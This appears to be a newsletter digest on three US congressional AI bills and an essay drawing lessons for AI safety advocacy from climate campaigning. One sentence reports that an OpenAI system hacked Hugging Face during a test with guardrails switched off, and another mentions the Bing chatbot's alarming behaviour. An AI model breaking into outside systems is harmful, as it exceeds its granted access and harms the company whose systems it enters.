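Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

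- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

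The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three and has a Republican backer, which suggests that support for strict rules need not be limited to one party. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time, and even a short partisan delay would let it grow further before the measures began.

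### A climate campaigner's advice

*Notes from the other existential risk* says climate advocates relied too much on facts and fear. They made better graphs and repeated that 97% of scientists agreed, but constant warnings of doom led people to denial and helplessness. The essay suggests that AI safety advocates may be repeating the mistake by leading with bioweapons and catastrophe. In an Anthropic survey it cites, 64% of people were worried about job losses and 27% about rogue AI, which came last. The Politico poll fits this account, since many people who think AI might destroy humanity still don't want to slow down.

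The essay recommends starting from everyday concerns, as the midterm candidates did. This partly conflicts with the advice to avoid a second cause. Concerns about jobs and children could bring in many more supporters, but a law on electricity bills or chatbots for teenagers would do little to prevent a loss of control.

Climate campaigners also spent years treating adaptation, such as preparing for floods, as surrender. Al Gore dismissed it in 1992 as a kind of laziness but had changed his mind by 2008. Adaptation remains underfunded. According to the essay, AI safety advocates should avoid treating protection against harm as a rival to prevention. Borwein and colleagues' results suggest that this rivalry could become partisan, at least over jobs.

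Both movements have hoped that a crisis would force governments to act. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, the reader who later warned Tegmark about polarisation welcomed the alarming behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a chance to change minds. The climate campaigner is more doubtful, because neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to reform on anything like the scale of the problem. After an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some people played the incident down as a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off, and news coverage turned to other stories.

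The essay draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. The campaigner thinks AI governance has plenty of proposals but not yet a broad movement. Germany's history with nuclear power fits Krznaric's explanation, because Chernobyl strengthened an existing anti-nuclear movement. The ozone hole fits less well, because governments acted within two years without much of a mass movement, helped by a chemical industry that expected to profit from the substitutes.

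The campaigner sees limits to the comparison. AI developers promise enormous benefits, such as curing cancer, that nobody claimed for fossil fuels. Some of those benefits are real, which makes restraint much harder to argue for. Climate scientists also had years to build a consensus that reassured policymakers, while AI safety advocates are still building theirs and may run out of time.
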